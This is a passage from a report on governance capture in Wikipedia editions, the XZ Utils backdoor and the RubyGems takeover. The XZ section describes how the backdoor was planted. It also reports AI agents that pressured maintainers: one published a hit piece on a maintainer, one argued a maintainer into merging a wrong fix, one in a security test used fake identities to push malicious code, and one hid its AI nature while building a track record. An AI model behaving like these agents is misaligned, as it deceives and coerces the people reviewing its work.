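The interviews are good evidence of how the takeover worked. People who were there described the same private channels, arbitrary blocks and closed appointments. The three researchers, none of whom was fluent in the languages, found matching themes in machine translations of the two editions' discussion pages. Two former administrators who reportedly had key roles in the capture did not reply to the researchers, so the account comes largely from people who opposed the group or regarded capture as a threat.

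The evidence is weaker on why the two editions diverged. Only four interviewees had been editing either one since 2004 or 2005, and they were recalling events from more than 15 years earlier. The account of quick promotion comes from a founder of the edition that did well, who has a reason to think the founders' choices mattered.

Two main cases are too few to separate the causes. Serbian Wikipedia had more open offices and better rules, but also about 75% more active editors, a local chapter and a more even political balance. The researchers argue that the closed leadership on Croatian Wikipedia widened the gap in editors by driving people away. That is plausible, though Serbian also has more native speakers, 7.3 million against 4.9 million.

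Formal rules could help a project escape capture, but they could also result from its having escaped. Administrators who want to act without limits have no reason to write a procedure for their own removal, so the bare Croatian page of June 2021 may have resulted from the group's long rule. Showing that rules protect a project would require knowing which rules existed before the group took over.

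It is also unclear whether anyone compared the editions and picked Croatian Wikipedia as a valuable target. Friends who were already editing it may have stayed and gained control.

The model is therefore best treated as a well-informed hypothesis, and Wikipedia is a good place to test it. Kharazian and colleagues note reports of similar governance problems on the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions. On the Azerbaijani edition, volunteers complained of abusive blocks, sockpuppets and decisions made in private chat groups. The discussion closed in 2019 with one administrator removed, and a steward acknowledged that the problems went deeper. Because Wikipedia keeps old versions of its policy pages, researchers could check which of the roughly 300 editions had early procedures for removing administrators and compare how the editions fared.

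### When the Foundation acted by itself

In September 2021, about three months after the report on Croatian Wikipedia, the Foundation intervened in the Chinese edition. It banned seven people from mainland China from all its sites, citing "infiltration concerns", after an investigation into an unofficial group of Wikipedia editors there. Another 12 people, including four of the ten most active administrators on Chinese Wikipedia, lost their administrative rights on Chinese-language projects.

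Press reports later alleged that the administrators had promoted a pro-Beijing viewpoint, meddled in elections and harassed other volunteers, in one case to the point of physical assault. Kharazian and colleagues point out that capture may happen differently than it did in Croatia when a government applies pressure. China had blocked the Chinese edition since 2015 and all of Wikipedia since 2019, so mainland editors were already working on a site their government did not want people to read.

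The Foundation took similar action in December 2022, when it banned 16 users in the Middle East and North Africa, seven of them administrators of Arabic Wikipedia. It described the problem as propaganda by people with a conflict of interest. Democracy for the Arab World Now, a human rights organization, went further and accused the Saudi government of controlling the banned users.

The bans on Chinese Wikipedia were far quicker and more forceful than anything the Foundation did about Croatian Wikipedia. They are also harder for outsiders to assess, because they followed an internal investigation and an edit history doesn't show whether a government directed someone. On Croatian Wikipedia, anyone who reads the language can look up old versions of the Jasenovac article.

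### Paid edits from London

Clients can also pay for changes to articles without controlling any office. In January 2026, *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*, published in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's newsletter TBIJ Uncovered, reported that Portland Communications had hired middlemen to edit Wikipedia for clients including Qatar. Six former employees who had worked on some of these projects told the Bureau that Qatar wanted criticism of its human rights record to be less prominent. Portland and Qatar did not respond to the Bureau.

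If the account is right, this was hidden influence over content, and it broke Wikipedia's rule that paid editors must say who pays them. It was not capture, because other editors kept all their powers to reverse the changes, although they had to notice the changes first. Alberto Fittarelli of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, says that small edits are effective "precisely because they are hardly noticeable" (Citizen Lab, *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires*, 2026).

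The reporters could examine the edits in Wikipedia's public logs, but they needed insiders to learn who had paid for them. Winning the insiders' trust took months because PR staff usually sign strict confidentiality agreements. Portland had been caught editing Wikipedia before, which seems to have made the firm more careful but not stopped it. One former employee said the question afterward was how to continue "without getting caught".

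### Off-site campaigns on English Wikipedia

English Wikipedia has a stronger institution for such disputes than Croatian Wikipedia had. Its Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers, can ban any editor and strip administrators of their powers. Since 2024 the committee has dealt repeatedly with canvassing, which means inviting people to a discussion because they are likely to take a particular side.

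In January 2024 the committee announced on Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard* that one or more banned editors had been canvassing discussions about Israel and Palestine since at least October 2023, and asking others to make edits for them, to promote a pro-Israel view. The announcement listed the discussions they had targeted. Such a list helps other editors see where apparent agreement may not be independent, even if no one identifies the culprits.

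The committee also acted against coordination on the other side, banning two editors indefinitely and restricting three more over off-site canvassing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Wikipedia suspends pro-Palestine editors coordinating efforts behind the scenes*. In early 2025 it closed a wider case on the same subject and barred eight editors from the topic, according to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*. The eight included editors from both sides.

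That case also produced a new penalty, which limits an editor to making no more than one third of their edits in any 30-day period to pages about the Arab–Israeli conflict, counting only articles, drafts and their discussion pages (Bri, 2025, *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*). Anyone can check compliance by counting edits, without having to decide whether the editor is biased. The conflict pages were already closed to accounts with fewer than 500 edits or less than 30 days' standing, a much higher bar for newcomers than the ISO committees had set.

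In April 2025 the committee banned two more editors from the whole site for misconduct outside it. It had reviewed a 244-page dossier about a pro-Palestinian group's Discord server. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) says the Journal had published the dossier. Some editors called the decision "toothless" and complained that it had taken too long. The committee can read every edit on Wikipedia but not private chats, so it partly depends on outsiders for evidence, and those most willing to collect it may favour one side. In March 2026, more than a year after the wider case had closed, Wikipedia's *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment* page still listed a pending request to clarify the case's terms.

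Ordinary editors can impose bans too. In June 2026 they banned Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and has long accused it of left-wing bias. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for Canvassing* reports a "clear consensus" that Sanger had canvassed off the site and was not there to help build an encyclopedia. Sanger presented the ban as further proof of bias.

Wikipedia's rule protects discussions from a sudden crowd of partisans, whether they were recruited secretly or through an open appeal to someone's followers on social media. But established editors could use a rule this broad to keep critics out, much as the Croatian administrators used a rule against hate speech. On English Wikipedia, critics can at least read the discussion that led to a ban and appeal the ban to people who did not impose it.

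## The XZ Utils backdoor, 2021–2024

Many software projects, unlike English Wikipedia, have only one person in charge. XZ Utils, a free set of file compression tools, was one. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, gradually shared control with a contributor called Jia Tan. In February 2024 Tan published a version with a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that ran it.

### A hobby project that Linux relied on

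Collin designed the .xz format with some help between 2005 and 2008. Its files are about 30% smaller than those in the older gzip format, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), and developers adopted it for distributing software, including the core of Linux. Many corporate servers run Linux, usually as part of a "distribution" such as Debian, Ubuntu or Fedora, which bundles it with thousands of other programs. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. On some distributions, the program that handles remote logins also loaded XZ code, so someone who controlled XZ Utils could take control of a server.

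None of this brought Collin a salary or a team. He had long thought about finding a co-maintainer, but a candidate would have needed the skills, the time and a lasting interest in file compression. The companies that used XZ Utils could leave the work to others, just as members of large groups can in Olson's theory.

### From first patch to publishing rights

Tan's first patch, a proposed change to the code, reached the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. It added a small, harmless settings file. More patches followed, and they look fine in retrospect. Tan also worked on other projects and wrote more than 500 patches in all, according to Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky.

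In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began to complain on the mailing list that Tan's patches were waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of XZ still had a maintainer. Collin apologized for being slow and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar wrote in June that the maintainer had lost interest or didn't care. Collin replied that the cause was mostly long-term mental health issues, and that "this is an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested handing part of the work to someone else. By 29 June Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

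The handover took another nine months, as Cox's dates show:

| Date | What Jia Tan gained |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Membership of the project's group on GitHub, the site that hosted the code |
| November 2022 | Bug reports, which now went to both maintainers |
| By 30 December 2022 | The right to add code directly |
| March 2023 | The right to publish new versions |
| January 2024 | Control of the project's web page |

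Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024 and published it the next day in version 5.6.0. A revised version followed on 9 March. Later that month several accounts, one of them in the name of Hans Jansen, pressed Debian to adopt the new version. When a Debian contributor questioned how the update was being handled, one account asked for a fix instead of a "policy debate". Debian updated its package on 27 March. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, privately warned Debian on 28 March and told the public the next day, 34 days after the first backdoored release. By then the backdoor was in test versions of Debian and Fedora.

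Tan had shared control of the project for over a year and used it against those who relied on XZ Utils. *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die*, a catalogue of project failures, lists the case under "captured maintainer". But the control did not last. Collin's *xz backdoor* explains that Tan only had access to what was on GitHub, while Collin alone held the main website and its copy of the code. Collin cut Tan off from the project's email address on 30 March and published clean versions in May. He could not have done this if he had handed over everything, as Ens proposed for part of the project.

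### How a slow login gave it away

Freund found the backdoor by accident. According to The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack*, Freund was trying to make a computer run faster and noticed a program using more processing power than it should. Freund's measurements showed that the remote-login program took significantly longer than normal to reject a nonexistent user. Bachmeyer (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, pointed out that the parts of the backdoor known by mid-April did not explain this delay.

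Other people had noticed symptoms earlier. From 4 March, a tool that checks programs for memory errors reported problems with XZ on Red Hat's distributions, which include Fedora. Tan responded with what looked like a fix. The people who saw the errors had no reason to doubt the project's maintainer, so errors that might have exposed the attack became a reason to install the newer version.

Code review missed the backdoor partly because a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval. Tan put part of the backdoor among test files, which in a compression project are often unreadable to humans. According to Freund's report, quoted by Openwall (2024), another part was not in the public code and appeared only in the release archives, the packaged copies that maintainers upload for distributions to use.

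An administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told The Intercept that Freund could find the backdoor only because the project was open. That seems right, but he started investigating because of an unexplained delay, which a more careful attacker might have avoided.

### Who was Jia Tan?

Nobody had identified Tan when Fortune (2024) called the attack "probably a state-sponsored operation" that April. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), the report of a meeting of government specialists on software security, still refers only to "the adversaries". The argument for a state rests on the attackers' skill and patience, since few criminals would spend more than two years on unpaid maintenance before attempting anything. State involvement is a reasonable guess, but this evidence doesn't point to any particular country.

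The evidence that several of the accounts worked together is stronger. Kumar and Ens had no online presence beyond these exchanges. The accounts that used the email service Proton Mail had encryption keys created on the day of their first posts or a few days before, although an older account can also have a new key. Cox thinks the accounts were probably fakes created to pressure Collin.

Securelist considers three explanations: a small team ran the whole operation, one person did, or Tan was a genuine contributor whom someone recruited or manipulated in early 2024. Tan's malicious changes came at unusual hours compared with earlier work, which is consistent with a second person using the account, but also with one person in a hurry. The Hans Jansen account makes the third explanation less likely. It submitted a change in June 2023 that the backdoor later relied on, disappeared, and returned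 in March 2024 to promote the backdoored version. The change could have been innocent, but the account's return is hard to explain as a coincidence.

People also tried to work out Tan's location from the time zones recorded with each change. In his code review on the Tukaani website, Collin gives mundane explanations for the odd time zones, such as one developer recording a change in another's name with permission.

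### Cruder approaches elsewhere

On 15 April 2024, Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, the heads of two open-source foundations, warned in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* that XZ Utils was probably not an isolated case. The alert describes a series of similar emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts 35 JavaScript projects, sent under different names but from overlapping addresses. The senders demanded an update to a popular project to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" and wanted to become maintainers despite having done little for the project. The foundation gave none of them access. It saw a similar pattern at two projects it did not host and alerted their leaders and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

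Bachmeyer doubted that the senders were the same group, because Tan had contributed for a long time before gaining any power, while they asked for it at once. Bachmeyer thought they were ordinary criminals copying a technique they had just read about. If so, the alert is evidence that the idea spread, but not that there were other long-term infiltrators like Tan. The emails also went to a council with security policies, whereas Collin had been answering alone.

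Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam advise maintainers to be wary of urgency, endorsements from unknown accounts, and exchanges that leave them feeling inadequate. The last warning fits Collin's correspondence well, but it also fits much honest correspondence, since users of free software have always complained about slow maintainers. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), a study of Tan's activity, likewise concludes that such a pattern is still hard to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic newcomer.

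### How many projects have one maintainer

About half of the 13,000 most downloaded packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, have a single maintainer, according to Open Source Security (2025). Each of the 13,000 had more than a million downloads in a month. The share is lower only among the ten packages with over a billion downloads, one of which has a single maintainer.

*weekend at bernies* (2026) examines whether anyone would respond if something went wrong in 5,874 code repositories behind the most heavily used packages on 16 package managers. In 48.8% of them, developers had made regular changes or published a release within a year. Another 20.2% were dormant, meaning that little happened but someone still responded. In 12.1%, the owner had closed the project or nobody responded to reports. The rest had received no reports, so their responsiveness couldn't be tested. Among the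 dead and dormant packages, 1,414 had only one account that could publish. That is about a sixth of the 8,606 packages surveyed, not counting any active packages with only one such account.

The dormant projects are the most similar to XZ Utils in 2022. An attacker cannot win the trust of a maintainer who has left, but 156 of the dormant repositories had exactly one person with the power to make changes who was active during the year. That person also has to deal with a growing number of machine-written reports. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that many people who now submit security flaws can't answer maintainers' questions about them.

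### A good record in two weeks

Tan gained the right to add code directly about 14 months after submitting a first patch. Tan spent part of that time building a record of good work. Such a record was a fair test of commitment as long as good work took effort.

On 1 February 2026 an AI agent called Kai Gritun got a GitHub account. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests* reports that within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests, or proposed changes, across 95 repositories. Twenty-two of the projects, including the widely used development tool Nx, accepted changes after human review. Nx's maintainers did not know they were dealing with an AI. The agent then emailed maintainers to offer paid services, citing the accepted work as proof of competence.

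Nobody has shown malice here. The agent's work may well have helped the projects, and none of them is known to have given it the right to publish. Collin promoted Tan after months of private collaboration, and a list of small fixes is no substitute for that. But a good record gets a newcomer noticed, and *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) finds that a contributor's reputation still affects whether maintainers accept changes, even when an AI agent wrote them. If such a record takes two weeks and almost no labour, it no longer shows that anyone cares about the project.

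AI agents can also pressure volunteers. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh closed an agent's pull request to matplotlib, a Python charting library, and the agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice (*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, 2026). In May, a developer reported on Fedora's mailing lists that an apparent AI system had answered objections to an incorrect fix until the maintainer gave in and merged it. Fedora's reviewer found nothing outright malicious, and developers reversed the patches to its installer, according to Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns*. One of the installer's developers said preparation for an XZ-style attack could look very similar. In July, an AI agent in a security test by Britain's AI Security Institute used fake identities to press a real maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused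 (AISI's *Incident Report*).

### What projects ask of AI contributors

Most projects with a policy have not banned AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes the usual terms as disclosure, human involvement and a person who is accountable for the result. Scientific Python, which publishes guidance for research software, collects examples of more specific rules:

| Project | Rule |
|---|---|
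| Linux kernel | Contributors disclose AI help, and a human answers for the code |
| NumPy | A maintainer agrees to the change before anyone submits AI-assisted work |
| LLVM, Mozilla | No AI on tasks set aside for beginners |
| Homebrew | One open AI-assisted pull request per contributor |
| curl | Security reports disclose AI use, and a human checks them first |
| Fedora | Reviewers may use AI for help but not to accept or reject a change |

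Disclosure helps with honest contributors but would not have stopped Tan, who lied about much more than tools. Limits on volume depend less on honesty. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes how GitHub now lets a project cap the number of open pull requests from people who cannot change its code directly, with exceptions for trusted contributors. The cap reduces the volume, but someone still has to decide which contributors to trust.

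The rules also disadvantage real newcomers. *You can contribute if you* (2026), a study of such policies, warns that AI may let contributors skip the learning and trust-building that prepare them to become maintainers, but also that some people can take part only with AI's help, for example because of a language barrier. Enforcement can be curt. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers had closed most of the pull requests in its sample without comment. A beginner treated this way may not come back, and projects like XZ Utils need people to succeed their maintainers.

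### Would the proposed remedies have worked?

Paying maintainers addresses the weakness that the attackers exploited first. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam call well-supported maintainers the "primary deterrent", and point to Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund and to Alpha-Omega, which Microsoft, Google and Amazon finance. Because donors tend to overlook low-level software like XZ Utils, *showing our work* (2026) describes a fund that collects money for a whole programming language and distributes it among the packages that others depend on most. Collin opened a donations account in January 2025, after the attack had made XZ Utils widely known.

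Funding would have given Collin more time, but not necessarily someone to share the work. It also turns a hobby into an obligation, which not every volunteer wants. And it can give sponsors a way to pressure maintainers, which was an issue in the later dispute over RubyGems.

Two-person approval means that no one can add code or publish a version alone. In their alert, the foundations recommend a second reviewer "if possible", even for a maintainer's own changes. Security specialists also warned against relying on one person's judgement for approval, in response to the AI Security Institute's test (Mitchell, 2026, in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*). Volunteers may object that they have no second person, and about half of npm's most popular packages can't meet the requirement, at least without outside help.

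A second approver also doesn't help if that person is the attacker. Collin reworked Jansen's June 2023 change and Tan merged it, so two people did handle it. And a rule that covered only the public code would have missed what Tan put in the release archives. Two-person approval would probably have made the attack harder if it had also applied to releases and the second person had come from outside the project. Foundations and companies that depend on a package could supply these reviewers.

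Reproducible builds let anyone rebuild a program from its source and check that the result is identical to the published one. They would have helped only if the rebuild had started from the public code, because a rebuild from Tan's archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Collin says the malicious files in the public code were harmless without the part that Tan left out of it, so a distribution that built from the public code would have been safe from this attack. Arch Linux switched to doing that for XZ the day Freund reported the backdoor. Checking an archive against the public code takes volunteers less work than a second review, since a computer can do the comparison, but many projects add legitimate files to their archives and would have to stop or explain each one. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, match different defences to different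 stages of the attack, which makes sense because this check would not detect a backdoor placed entirely in the public code.

Identity checks face the strongest opposition. Participants at the government summit wanted to know who was behind the software they used, and the foundations suggest asking whether anyone has met a maintainer at an event. Open Source Security objects that this leads to judging developers by nationality, citing a news story that treated one developer as a risk for being Russian. A hostile state is unlikely to use its own nationals' real names, and nothing about the name "Jia Tan" pointed to such a state. A state could also supply documents for a false identity, so checks would mostly burden honest volunteers who can't travel or prefer a pseudonym.

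Knowing that an account belongs to a real person may not establish who is using it. In the Fedora case, the account belonged to an existing contributor, who said someone had stolen the login details. The reviewer, Adam Williamson, noticed that the emails making this claim didn't read like the contributor's earlier ones. He could not tell whether the claim was true, whether the contributor had been running the AI system all along, or whether an attacker was still writing the replies.

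## The dispute over control of RubyGems, 2025–2026

In September 2025 the nonprofit Ruby Central took control of RubyGems and Bundler, two tools for installing software written in the Ruby programming language, and most of their active maintainers lost access. The people in this dispute had worked together for years, whereas the XZ Utils backdoor came from a contributor whose name nobody could trace. Those involved in the RubyGems dispute disagree about who owned the projects and whether the e-commerce company Shopify used its sponsorship to force the takeover.

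### Who owned what

Ruby programmers share code in packages called gems. The RubyGems tool installs gems, and Bundler works out which versions a program needs. Both normally download from RubyGems.org, which serves tens of billions of downloads a year. The tools and the site's code are all open source, and "RubyGems" can mean the tool, the service or the whole group of projects.

Ruby Central began in 2001 as a conference organizer. It helped pay for RubyGems.org's hosting from the start, but volunteers did most of the work (Brockmeier, 2025, *The RubyGems.org takeover*). From 2015 a second nonprofit, Ruby Together, founded by longtime Bundler maintainer André Arko, paid for some of the development. The two organizations' *Merger agreement* (published in 2025) notes that people confused them, since one paid the hosting bill and the other paid the developers. After they merged in 2021, Ruby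 Central paid for both hosting and development.

Brockmeier found nothing in the agreement that gave Ruby Central control of the code. In its *Source of Truth Update* (2025), Ruby Central bases its authority on the projects' description pages, which had listed it as their manager since the merger. Critics reply that paying for open-source work doesn't make anyone its owner. But even Drapper, one of the main critics, calls ownership a "tricky" word in *The RubyGems takeover from the perspective of an open source developer*, because an open licence gives up most control. Anyone can copy Bundler's code, so the dispute is over who can change the official copy and publish the next version under its name.

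The projects and the service were also hard to separate. One GitHub account held both the public code and private files for running the site, and members of certain teams on that account could update the live site. Ruby Central therefore couldn't fully remove someone from the service without changing permissions on the projects' account. But Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, had no administrator rights on the account. In February 2025, Arko had removed the last person who held those rights on Ruby Central's behalf.

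That detail comes from the *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026), the fullest version of events from Ruby Central's side, by Richard Schneeman (known online as schneems). He joined Ruby Central's open-source committee in October 2025, after the takeover, and was its only member when he published the report. He is not neutral, but he had the account's access logs and spent more than 20 hours on interviews and leads.

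### From the first change to the handover

Arko resigned from a paid advisory role at Ruby Central in June 2025 but kept a paid on-call job. Samuel Giddins, Ruby Central's security engineer, gave notice in August, and that month the two released rv, a tool that might one day replace RubyGems and Bundler. They intended to remain maintainers of the existing projects, but Ruby Central wanted to end their access to the service.

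| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September | At Ruby Central's request, the maintainer Hiroshi Shibata makes Haught an owner of the GitHub account and downgrades Arko, Giddins and Martin Emde |
| 14 September | Emde proposes written rules for governing the projects |
| 15 September | Shibata restores the three, and Haught remains an owner |
| 18 September | Ruby Central's board votes to remove Arko's and Giddins's access, and Haught removes them, Emde and David Rodríguez |
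| 19 September | Ellen Dash, another maintainer who has lost access, makes the dispute public |
| 17 October | Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, announces that the Ruby core team is taking over both projects |

Dash wrote in an early report that Shibata had removed everyone else on 9 September, but the logs show that the three downgraded maintainers could still change the code. The logs also support Haught's claim that part of the later removal was an accident. He used a setting that expelled people from the whole account, so they could return only by accepting a new invitation. Rodríguez, who had contributed more changes to Bundler than anyone, was among those expelled by mistake, and he declined to come back. Josef Šimánek still had access but gave it up in protest on 23 September.

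Outsiders could not check any of this at the time. GitHub makes changes to open-source code public, but it shows people's roles only to certain members of a project. One of the parties published the logs in a report six months later.

Emde's governance proposal came too late, because the two sides were already fighting over the powers it would have defined. Mike McQuaid, who tried to mediate, advises other projects to settle governance and money issues before they become a problem (*Ruby Central report reopens wounds over RubyGems repo takeover*).

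### Did Shopify set a condition?

Both sides agree that Ruby Central had lost a large sponsor. The company behind Sidekiq, a Ruby product, withdrew its sponsorship of $250,000 a year because Ruby Central had invited David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the Ruby on Rails framework, to speak at its conference. Hansson's political views had alienated part of the Ruby community, and he had joined Shopify's board the year before.

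Drapper writes in *Shopify, pulling strings at Ruby Central, forces Bundler and RubyGems takeover* that this left Ruby Central almost entirely dependent on Shopify. Shopify then allegedly threatened to stop paying unless Ruby Central took full control of the projects and kept Arko out. Drapper, a former Shopify employee, spoke to about a dozen people involved and saw a recording of a meeting between Haught and the maintainers. But the claims about Shopify rest on anonymous sources, and he doesn't know how each director voted.

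Several maintainers support him. In *Why I leave Ruby Central*, Šimánek (posting as simi, 2025) said he had confirmed the parts about Ruby Central through multiple independent sources. Arko told Brockmeier he had heard directly that corporate sponsors required his removal. None of them says he saw the demand himself, and some may have heard about it from the same people.

The best evidence for the critics comes from Freedom Dumlao, a director who voted for the takeover. He wrote that the board faced a deadline, and that without new controls it would "lose the funding that we use to keep those things online". He did not name a sponsor. Ruby Central later denied that any sponsor had set a deadline and said the timeline was its own. Dumlao may have misunderstood, and he qualified his account with "as far as I understand". But the denial doesn't explain why a director believed, when he voted,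 that the money depended on it.

Jean Boussier, who left Shopify in August 2025 after friction with its chief executive, defends the company. Two former colleagues assured him that Shopify had never threatened to withdraw its funding, though this account is also second-hand.

On 19 September, Ruby Central gave its reasons in *Strengthening the Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* (2025), citing legal advice, a security audit and a rise in attacks on software supply chains. Haught told the people he had removed that the board had forced him to act because of "legal risk". The concern was reasonable, because people who had left, or were leaving, could still access live servers, and Ruby Central lacked legal agreements with some of the people who ran them.

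In August, Arko had also offered to do his on-call work for free in exchange for the site's access logs, which contain users' internet addresses. His offer would have saved $48,000 a year. Ruby Central says the offer crossed ethical and legal lines and led it to remove access. Arko says he wanted information about companies, not individuals.

Ruby Central's security work was poor. About two weeks after the takeover, Arko found that he could still get into the site's Amazon hosting account. Ruby Central treated his use of that access as a security incident, although it found no sign that anything had been compromised. In October it said it had seen no measurable rise in attacks on RubyGems.org. None of this proves that security was a pretext, since an organization can be sincerely worried about security and still forget to change a password.

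The incident report weakens one version of the critics' story. An anonymous source told Drapper that Ruby Central received an offer of long-term funding at the Rails World conference on 4 and 5 September, on condition that certain maintainers left. But Haught had already written to the committee on 26 August that he was planning on "accelerating removing André". schneems interviewed five people who attended a meeting at the conference and believes the outcome would have been the same without that meeting.

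That message doesn't rule out earlier pressure, which some of Drapper's sources also allege. It concerns only one man's removal, whereas the board's vote three weeks later put two projects under Ruby Central's control. And schneems does not discuss Shopify's role or the deadline Dumlao described, the points that most needed an answer.

### How a funder gains influence without joining

Shopify had promised $1 million over four years, an average of $250,000 a year, which matched the amount Sidekiq had withdrawn. That is about 18% of the $1.4 million that Haught gave as the 2025 budget, so Drapper's phrase "almost entirely dependent" seems too strong if it refers only to cash. In June, Haught showed that about 62% of the funding came from grants, 23% came from members and corporate sponsors, and the rest was donated services.

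But the grants were running out, and Ruby Central had not raised enough for the year even before it lost Sidekiq. It could not easily lose another 18%, because it had to cover salaries and on-call pay every month. Sidekiq's departure therefore gave Shopify more power without any action by Shopify.

Shopify also supplied labour. By Drapper's account, its engineers were ready to take over on-call work as soon as the maintainers were gone. Tagwerker (2026) mentions in *Rails World '26* that a year later a senior Shopify developer was among the maintainers of RubyGems.org. Such help is probably harder to replace at short notice than money.

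A funder in this position may not need to demand anything. Directors can guess what it wants and vote for it in good faith, because the service needs money to keep running. Dumlao said that voting the other way would have felt like starting to shut Ruby Central down. Ruby Central's assurance that its contracts give sponsors no control does little to rule out sponsor influence, because that influence comes mainly from the freedom to stop paying, which a contract need not mention.

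Sidekiq also used that freedom, but it did so openly, and its founder explained why. Ruby Central kept its speaker and lost the funding. A board can refuse a sponsor, but each refusal leaves it with less money, which makes the next one harder.

### Capture or rescue?

The three tests of capture (concealment, departure from purpose, and loss of the means of removal) do not settle the matter. Shopify's presence on the board was public, since its engineering blog announced in January 2024 that an employee, Ufuk Kayserilioglu, had become a director (Rails at Scale's *Shopify at RubyConf 2023* (2024)). He also sat on the open-source committee, and the logs show that he carried out some of the removals on 18 September, after Ruby Central asked him to help. But Ruby Central has never published its board minutes, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone relayed a sponsor's demand.

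The bylaws didn't settle the conflict of interest either. They required interested directors to stand aside from votes on contracts and transactions (Ruby Central (2025)), but that rule doesn't clearly cover a vote on who controls a GitHub account.

Ruby Central's bylaws give it the purpose of providing "vital infrastructure" for Ruby. Securing the site fits that purpose, but driving away most of the people who understood it does not. Later changes to the software show no obvious favours to Shopify, if it wanted any. For example, one of the main additions lets users refuse any version of a gem until it has been public for some days, which protects small users as much as large ones.

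The site's users had no vote on removal even before the takeover, which moved control from one unelected group to another. Ruby Central has no voting members, and its directors elect one another. The maintainers were also a closed group. According to schneems, four of them insisted in the meeting with Haught that only existing administrators should choose new ones, from among people who had contributed code.

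A month later Ruby Central transferred ownership of both projects to the Ruby core team, which Matsumoto said was stepping in to provide "long-term stability and continuity" (LWN's *Transition of RubyGems Repository Ownership*). Ruby Central kept the site and a share in managing the code. The locked-out maintainers had no say in the transfer, but on 26 October they offered to step back from both projects to support it, as Socket reports. The early transfer is evidence against a plan for lasting control, although Arko suspects that Ruby Central did it because he would not drop his claim to the Bundler name.

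The forced transfer of control is therefore well documented, but capture by Shopify remains an allegation. The board's minutes and the letters it exchanged with sponsors could probably show whether the allegation is true. When people asked for both in October 2025, Ruby Central declined to release the minutes and did not say whether it would publish the letters.

### Leaving to build a rival

In early October 2025 the six maintainers who had lost or given up their access announced gem.coop, a competing service with rules modelled on those of the Homebrew project. Gem.coop copies every gem from RubyGems.org as soon as it is published, and programmers can switch by changing one line in a file. By August 2026 people could also publish gems there under their own names (gem.coop).

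Open licences make this remedy unusually easy. The founders could copy the packages without getting permission or winning a vote. An editor who gave up on Croatian Wikipedia could likewise move to the Serbo-Croatian edition, but would lose most of their readers.

A rival still can't copy the original's position as the default place to publish. Gem.coop's catalogue consists largely of what others upload to RubyGems.org, so it depends on the service it is meant to replace. By Arko's count, Ruby Central has lost nine of the ten people it was paying for open-source work before the dispute. Their departure hurt Ruby Central but left fewer people inside to object to its later decisions.

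The group around the rival server, gem.coop, also has a main backer. Sidekiq's founder put $100,000 into a fellowship that he runs with the gem.coop team, and it funded eight projects in 2026. He has promised another $100,000 for 2027 and wants to raise $150,000 more from other companies (Perham (2026), in *Coming soon*). The fellowship pays maintainers of Ruby projects, not the server's running costs, so he has less influence over gem.coop than a sponsor who covered those costs would have.

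### New rules at Ruby Central

In April 2026, Ruby Central announced that it was in "real financial jeopardy" and had parted with its executive director. It is seeking support through the Ruby Alliance, a group of companies that give money and engineering time and, in return, help set priorities. Shopify joined the Alliance after its own four-year programme ended in June. Ruby Central's review of that programme, *Ruby Shield*, argues that infrastructure like RubyGems should not depend on the generosity of one company. It also describes new access rules, including a list, which Ruby Central lacked in September 2025, of every permission to revoke when someone leaves.

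New bylaws that followed in June limit how many representatives any one company can have and stagger directors' terms, according to Ruby Central. Under a plan published days later, sponsors and community members would each choose a representative to help shape major decisions, while the board would keep legal control (Ruby Central's *Governance*). Five committees meant to bring in more people were still forming in late July, and Ruby Central had not yet explained how to apply (Ruby Central's *Community::SteeringCommittees*).

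These rules guard better against dependence on a single company than against dependence on sponsors as a group. Arko (2026), in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy*, points out that directors still choose new directors. Two of the five work for companies in the Alliance. One of them, Ran Craycraft, is president of the board and a managing director at the software consultancy thoughtbot, and he co-wrote thoughtbot's announcement that it was joining (Pytel and Craycraft (2026), in *Why thoughtbot is joining the Ruby Alliance*). A limit on each company's seats would not stop several sponsors with similar interests from filling the board together. A seat elected by gem authors or users would give someone outside the sponsors a vote, but the June plan offers gem authors and users a representative instead.

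Arko and Ruby Central had not resolved their dispute by the end of July 2026. Arko says that Ruby Central has been threatening to sue him since October 2025 over his access to the hosting account, and that it will withdraw the threat only if he gives up his claims to the Bundler name and to back pay.

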